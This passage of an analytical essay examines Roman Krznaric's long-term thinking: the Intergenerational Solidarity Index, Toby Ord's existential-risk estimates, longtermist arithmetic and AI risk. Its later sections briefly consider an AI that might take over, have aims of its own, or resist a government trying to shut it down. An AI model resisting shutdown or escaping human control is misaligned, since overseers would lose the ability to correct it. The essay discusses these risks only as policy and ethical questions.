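Whether the programme is partisan depends on how much Krznaric includes in its goal. If the goal is only to meet everyone's needs without ruining the Earth, Pinker, Aschenbrenner and most voters could accept it, and an assembly would still have everything to argue about. If it also includes giving up growth, the largest question is settled before the assembly meets. Krznaric moves between these versions without saying so. Suppose an assembly heard the evidence and voted for nuclear power and faster growth, believing that richer descendants would cope better. It would have done its job under the first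 version of the goal but failed under the second.

His other proposals would handle disagreement in opposite ways. He wants legal rights for future people, and cites a 1993 Philippine case in which a lawyer named Oposa successfully sued the government on behalf of 43 children over logging in old forests. Such rights take some choices away from majorities, including majorities of randomly chosen citizens. He also wants to move power to cities. Krznaric says that 279 American mayors pledged to keep to the aims of the Paris climate agreement after Donald Trump withdrew from it. If cities had more power, good ancestors who disagree could try different policies in different places and compare the results. Even a Burkean might welcome this, though it would not work for the atmosphere, which all cities share.

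Krznaric has tested his tolerance for disagreement at home. At the 2019 general election, he and Raworth gave their votes to their 11-year-old twins. The family debated the party manifestos, and the children told their parents how to vote. In a review, Green wondered what would have happened if they had chosen UKIP, the party that campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union. Four months later, Krznaric told RNZ in an interview that the twins "didn't exactly follow their parents' political opinions". He did not mention Green or say how the twins voted. If he carried out their wishes, he accepted in practice that someone can speak for the future and disagree with him about it, although a vote for UKIP would have been a harder test.

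### China and the Intergenerational Solidarity Index

Krznaric's answer on China relies on the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which covers 122 countries. The scientist Jamie McQuilkin developed it in a 2015 thesis at the University of Iceland, published it in a journal in 2018 and revised it for *The Good Ancestor*. *About the Index*, on Krznaric's website, sets out the method, which uses ten indicators.

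| Part | Indicator | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Forest cover | No net loss |
| Environment | Carbon footprint | $25,000 of GDP for each global hectare of footprint |
| Environment | Energy | All of it renewable or nuclear |
| Economy | Wealth inequality | A Gini coefficient of 60 or below, on a scale where 100 is total inequality |
| Economy | Current account | Balance or surplus |
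| Economy | Savings, adjusted for depleted resources | 20% of national income |
| Society | Primary schools | 10 pupils per teacher |
| Society | Child mortality | Half the level expected for the country's income, or less |
| Society | Birth rate | 1.8 children per woman, allowing for child deaths |
| Penalty | Fossil fuel extraction | None |

McQuilkin converts each of the first nine indicators to a score from 1 to 100 and averages the three in each part. He then combines the parts with a geometric mean, (*E* × *W* × *S*)^(1/3), where the letters stand for environment, economy (wealth) and society. A country that scores 90, 90 and 10 gets 43 rather than the ordinary average of 63, so high scores in two parts cannot fully make up for a low score in the third. Finally, he reduces the score of countries that extract a lot of fossil fuel per head.

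Krznaric uses the index to argue against the idea that only a benign dictator can save the planet. In the openDemocracy article *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, he compares countries' index scores with a standard measure of liberal democracy. The article dates from around the time of Green's review but does not mention it. The 60 democracies average 60 points, and the 62 autocracies average 42. Of the 25 highest-scoring countries, 21 are democracies, and of the 25 lowest-scoring, 21 are autocracies.

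In the podcast, Krznaric called China and Singapore outliers that were good at long-term thinking. In the article, he plays them down because they rank only 25th and 41st. But both rank above the average democracy, and China is ahead of Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. The full table in the *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* has two more awkward cases just above China: Belarus (20th) and Vietnam (21st).

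The ranks also depend heavily on the method. Between the 2018 version and the revision, Norway fell from 1st to 26th, while Singapore rose from 92nd to 41st and Iceland from 47th to 1st. Some of that reflects newer data, but McQuilkin also added the fossil fuel penalty and changed how he averaged the indicators.

National wealth could explain part of the gap between democracies and autocracies, since democracies tend to be richer. In *Doing Justice to the Future* (2018), McQuilkin found a rank correlation of 0.47 between a country's score on the original index and its GDP per head, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The correlation was 0.86 for the pupil-teacher ratio, because teachers cost money. He adjusts child mortality for income but does not adjust the pupil-teacher ratio, and Krznaric's article compares the two groups of countries without adjusting for income.

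Wealth alone cannot explain the scores. Nepal is poor and comes 3rd. Norway and Saudi Arabia are both rich oil producers, and Norway extracts more fossil fuel per head, but it scores 68 to Saudi Arabia's 34. Democracy doesn't fully explain the scores either, since democratic Ghana scores 32 and one-party Vietnam scores 70. Separating the effect of democracy from that of wealth would require comparing countries with similar incomes. Until that is done, the index is good evidence that autocracy does not reliably produce long-term policy, but weak evidence that democracy does.

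Some of the scoring favours one side in disputes it might help to settle. McQuilkin chose 1.8 children per woman partly because it would slowly shrink the population and so reduce environmental damage, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks that falling birth rates threaten the bond between generations. The carbon indicator, by contrast, favours a position at odds with Krznaric's. The 2018 version measured the footprint per person, which gave the United States 14 points and Malawi 100. The revised version measures GDP per unit of footprint, which by its formula gives them about 40 and 67. A country can now improve its carbon score by growing its economy, provided its footprint grows more slowly, which is the "green growth" Krznaric considers inadequate.

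None of this quite answers Green's worry about China, because no indicator measures political freedom. Krznaric addresses that separately in openDemocracy, where he says authoritarian governments are unlikely to do well on human rights and that benign dictatorships "don't stay benign for very long". The index is less help on neo-colonialism. Its methods page acknowledges that a trade surplus or a sovereign wealth fund may benefit one nation's descendants at the expense of people elsewhere, and limits the index to solidarity within nations. A country can therefore score well by looking after its own descendants, which a nationalist would also want.

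## Does it give too little weight to AI and other technological risks?

No reviewer seems to have argued at length that *The Good Ancestor* gives too little weight to AI and other technological risks. Green wrote about trade-offs, Christman about capital and Campbell about abortion, and none of them made this complaint. The criticism comes from comparing the book with the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, also published in 2020. Krznaric cites Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord thinks very little of that danger is ecological, yet Krznaric built his goal for the species, one-planet thriving, around ecological limits.

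### Where the one in six comes from

Ord gave a separate estimate for each danger. The figures cover permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | His view in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
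| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Not discussed |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Mixed |

In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord explained his estimate of the risk from unaligned AI, which is AI whose aims conflict with ours. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of the future. Multiplying the two gives 10%, a hundred times his figure for climate change.

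These estimates are one philosopher's judgments from 2020. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of the numbers had changed much. He considered climate risk lower, partly because the worst emissions pathway no longer looked realistic. On AI, he was encouraged that language models had learned so much about human values from people's writing, but alarmed that the largest companies in the world had begun racing one another.

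Ord has changed his advice more than his estimates. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book, he said it was extremely difficult for humanity to slow technological progress, and "I don't recommend that we try". By July 2026 he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). His median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, though he thought it might take more than a century.

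### Escape, split and fix

Krznaric told the FUTURES Podcast in 2020 that he had tried hard to see technology as a neutral tool but had become sceptical about some kinds. He discussed three hopes people place in technology.

The first, "techno-escape", is the dream of surviving by settling other planets, which Krznaric associates with the astronomer Carl Sagan. Krznaric wants people to learn to live on Earth first. He mentions Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a starship's passengers reach a new world after generations of travel and decide to come back. A novel can't show that settling space is impossible, and Ord thinks humanity could eventually spread across the galaxy. But he also thinks the hard part is surviving long enough to try, so he and Krznaric disagree more about what threatens the Earth than about space.

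"Techno-split" is the division of humanity into enhanced and ordinary people through longer lives, brain implants or uploaded minds. Like the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Krznaric fears that the rich will get these enhancements first and treat everyone else as colonists treated the colonised. He mentions superintelligence here, but he means people with chips in their heads and perfect memories. He does not raise the danger that most worries Ord, a machine more capable than people, with aims of its own.

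Krznaric comes close to this concern, though. He expects the cyborgs of the next couple of centuries to fall in love and get anxious as we do. He says the split between us and them will become dangerous when we can no longer recognise the same kinds of empathy in them. A machine might lack that empathy from the start.

Krznaric also calls many of these developments "pretty much inevitable", which is odd because he says that nothing in history is inevitable. Human cloning, which Ord discusses in his 2026 interview, is a good counterexample. Nobody has to inspect every laboratory to prevent it, because most researchers do not want to clone people. That fits Krznaric's own view that societies change by first changing what they believe.

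His third target is the "techno-fix", and his example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. He points out that there is no other planet to test it on, and that an experiment might stop the Asian monsoons and kill billions. "I don't think we have a right to impose those risks on future generations," he says. He invokes the precautionary principle of environmental law, which supports acting against a possible grave harm before the evidence is conclusive.

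Ord now makes a similar argument about superintelligence. He says that anyone imposing enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, and that Silicon Valley should not make the decision before most of the world has seriously considered it. In 2020 Krznaric was more willing than Ord to refuse a dangerous technology, but the one he wanted to refuse was geoengineering. His argument applies just as well to an AI that nobody could switch off.

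Engineered pandemics get only a brief mention in the podcast, as one reason long-term thinking is urgent. Ord considers them a far greater risk than natural ones because somebody might design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. He favours filtering the air in shared buildings, killing germs with ultraviolet light, and sequencing the genetic material in waste water to catch unknown diseases early. He compares the possible gains from clean air to those from clean water in the 19th century. Krznaric's favourite example of cathedral thinking is the London sewers, so he could support these measures without changing his framework.

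### Seven trillion people

Krznaric cites an estimate that can be used to argue for putting extinction first: 6.75 trillion people will be born over the next 50,000 years. Multiplying that number by one percentage point of extinction risk gives an expected loss of 67.5 billion lives, almost nine times his 2020 population figure of 7.7 billion.

Ord says that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) similarly values cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points at more than eight million lives. Including the future people Krznaric counts makes the stakes more than 800 times larger.

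A longtermist would put extinction first because it would prevent all future births. A famine that killed a billion people would be horrific, but trillions could still be born afterwards. On Ord's 2020 figures, AI threatens about 675 billion expected lives and climate change about 6.75 billion. The comparison is rough, since some existential catastrophes would leave survivors.

The calculation also assumes that the danger passes. Krznaric's figure implies 13.5 billion births a century. If a one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would last about five more centuries on average, and about 67.5 billion people would be born instead of 6.75 trillion. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth about 675 million lives. The larger figure therefore depends on people reducing the risk and keeping it low for 500 centuries, which would take the kind of lasting institutions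 Krznaric wants.

Someone who reasons from justice or stewardship need not add up lives. Justice concerns what we owe to people who will exist, and if nobody is born, there is nobody whose rights we have violated. Extinction would still be dreadful because it would kill everyone alive and end everything that earlier generations handed down, but a higher estimate of how many descendants we might have had would not make it worse.

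Adding up lives can also lead to strange conclusions. *A case against strong longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from an estimate that $100 given to the best charities saves 0.025 lives. If there are 10²⁴ future lives, it would be cost-effective to spend the entire GDP of the United States to cut extinction risk by 0.0000000000005%. With Krznaric's figure of 6.75 trillion future lives, the same spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.07 percentage points to be cost-effective, which is much less absurd.

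Krznaric can reason from justice, but his appeal to the size of the future population makes this harder. After giving the seven trillion figure in the podcast, he asks, "What are we doing for them? That's the moral question." A longtermist could fairly ask why the number should matter for carbon and not for AI. Krznaric could reply that the figure is the number of people we might wrong by leaving them a ruined planet, not the number we have a duty to bring into existence. That reply is consistent, but it means he can't use the size of the future population as a reason to prevent extinction.

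By September 2024 the connection with longtermism had become an embarrassment, because longtermism was associated with the jailed cryptocurrency mogul Sam Bankman-Fried. EU Scream interviewed Krznaric that month and asked in its introduction how a concern for future generations could be "kept separate" from longtermism and effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. His earlier work suggests an answer. One-planet thriving sets limits that people must respect but doesn't require them to maximise anything. He also looks to citizens and social movements to bring about change, whereas effective altruists often start by asking where a donor's money would do the most good.

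### The case for putting ecology first

Ord's figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily. He asked readers not to treat them as precise, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. In the post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who writes as MichaelA doubts that they are even that precise, and notes that Ord does not clearly define "unaligned AI", which might or might not include people misusing an obedient system. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using evidence and established models, but Ord had to rely on his judgment for both parts of his AI estimate.

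Other experts give very different numbers. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The science writer Philip Ball rejects the idea in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling it a story imposed by the AI industry. The industry's interests may help explain why the story is so prominent, but they don't show whether it is true.

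The weakness of Ord's estimates does not show that Krznaric is right, though. If Ord's AI estimate were ten times too high, it would still be ten times his estimate for climate change. His climate estimate is also a judgment. A commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* replied to Ord that the UN's climate panel now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it used to, which could offset some of the good news about warming.

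A better defence is that Ord's table can understate indirect dangers. He puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, but thinks that great-power war effectively adds more than a full percentage point, over ten times as much. If droughts and failed harvests made such wars more likely, climate change would be more dangerous than its row in the table implies, though nobody knows by how much.

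His table also leaves out harm that humanity would survive. The people of 2150 may have to live with flooded cities and exhausted soils even if civilisation is never in danger. Krznaric considers this a serious injustice, and his argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

In 2020 there was also a practical argument for Krznaric's priorities. A campaigner could demand a carbon tax or a ban on new coal mines, whereas Ord advised people worried about the long-term future not to spend their energy arguing against technological progress. That defence is weaker now that Ord himself wants a moratorium. Gowers, who until recently worried more about climate change than AI, has agreed to advise a new institute that recruits mathematicians to work on AI safety, because he doesn't know how worried he should be and thinks the stakes are too high to remain unsure.

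### The Dutch stock exchange

Krznaric gave AI a chapter in *History for Tomorrow* (2024). He told Roell that AI had seemed too modern for history to help with, until he read *Why History Matters* by the historian John Tosh. Tosh's advice on analogies led him to ask whether people had ever created large systems that could get out of control. He found an example in the early 17th-century Netherlands, where the Dutch developed stock exchanges, public limited companies and marine insurance. This system soon escaped its makers' control and produced a series of financial crashes. The book's page on his website includes the question of how the origins of capitalism might "spark ideas for bringing AI under control".

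The chapter answers part of the charge, since Krznaric now starts from the problem of losing control. The analogy also works in some ways. Nobody has to intend a crash, because competition can push each trader into doing what is dangerous for everyone. Ord described something similar in his 2024 talk. AI companies had come to depend on corporate partners for computing power, and those partners wanted products quickly. He feared this would make it much harder for a laboratory to pull the emergency brake.

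But Tosh also warns historians to look for differences, and AI differs from finance in two large ways. A sufficiently capable AI, unlike a stock exchange, might have aims of its own and resist a government that tried to close it. Societies also survived their financial crashes and could write better rules afterwards, but Ord worries that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would deprive people of the smaller failures they usually learn from. Krznaric made much the same argument about geoengineering, where the first full experiment might leave no chance for a second.

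The comparison with capitalism can turn AI into a problem of corporate power, which Krznaric had already proposed to address by breaking up the big technology companies or taking them out of private hands. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, share his suspicion of the companies. They argue that as AI firms warn of the existential risks of their own products, the public that funds and fuels the technology should demand more than promises of economic growth.

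They are right that ownership matters, because a company under pressure to make money has reasons to take risks. But a public laboratory could also lose control of its AI, and breaking one company into three might create three competitors in the same race. Someone would still have to work out how to make the systems safe. Krznaric doesn't appear to have published a fuller answer in 2025 or 2026, although AI has advanced a lot since the book came out.

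### Would a good ancestor wait six weeks?

A hypothetical case shows how far the framework can go. Suppose a leading AI company delayed training its next model by six weeks to work on safety. The following analysis applies Krznaric's principles, but he should not be held to its conclusions.

One-planet thriving gives the least help in deciding whether to delay the training run, which would use about as much electricity six weeks later. An ecological critic would ask where the power comes from and whether the model is worth it. The other half of the goal, meeting everyone's needs, supports careful safety work, but it could also count against a delay if the model would help doctors find treatments sooner.

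Intergenerational justice supports the extra safety work, since many people who would suffer from a failure have no say in the decision. It also raises the objection that one company would have chosen both the length and the purpose of the delay. Krznaric would probably prefer a citizens' assembly, but selecting and briefing its members would take longer than six weeks. An assembly would be better suited to the larger question of whether anyone should build superintelligence.

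Precaution is the clearest guide. If the harm could be irreversible, the company should begin training only when it can show that training is safe, whether that takes six weeks or several years. Ord draws a similar distinction between a pause, after which work resumes automatically, and a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to lift it. On that view, a delay with a planned end date is too weak.

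When one company waits, others can carry on. If a less careful rival moves ahead, waiting could make everyone less safe, so precaution can't settle whether to wait when only one company follows it. A good ancestor would therefore have more reason to campaign for rules that bind every laboratory than to praise or blame one company for waiting six weeks.

Krznaric's six ways to think long term don't include precaution, and neither of Herman Daly's rules about resources and waste covers dangerous machines. Krznaric could add a third rule, that nobody may impose a risk of irreversible catastrophe on later generations without strong evidence of safety. He already held a very similar view about the monsoons.
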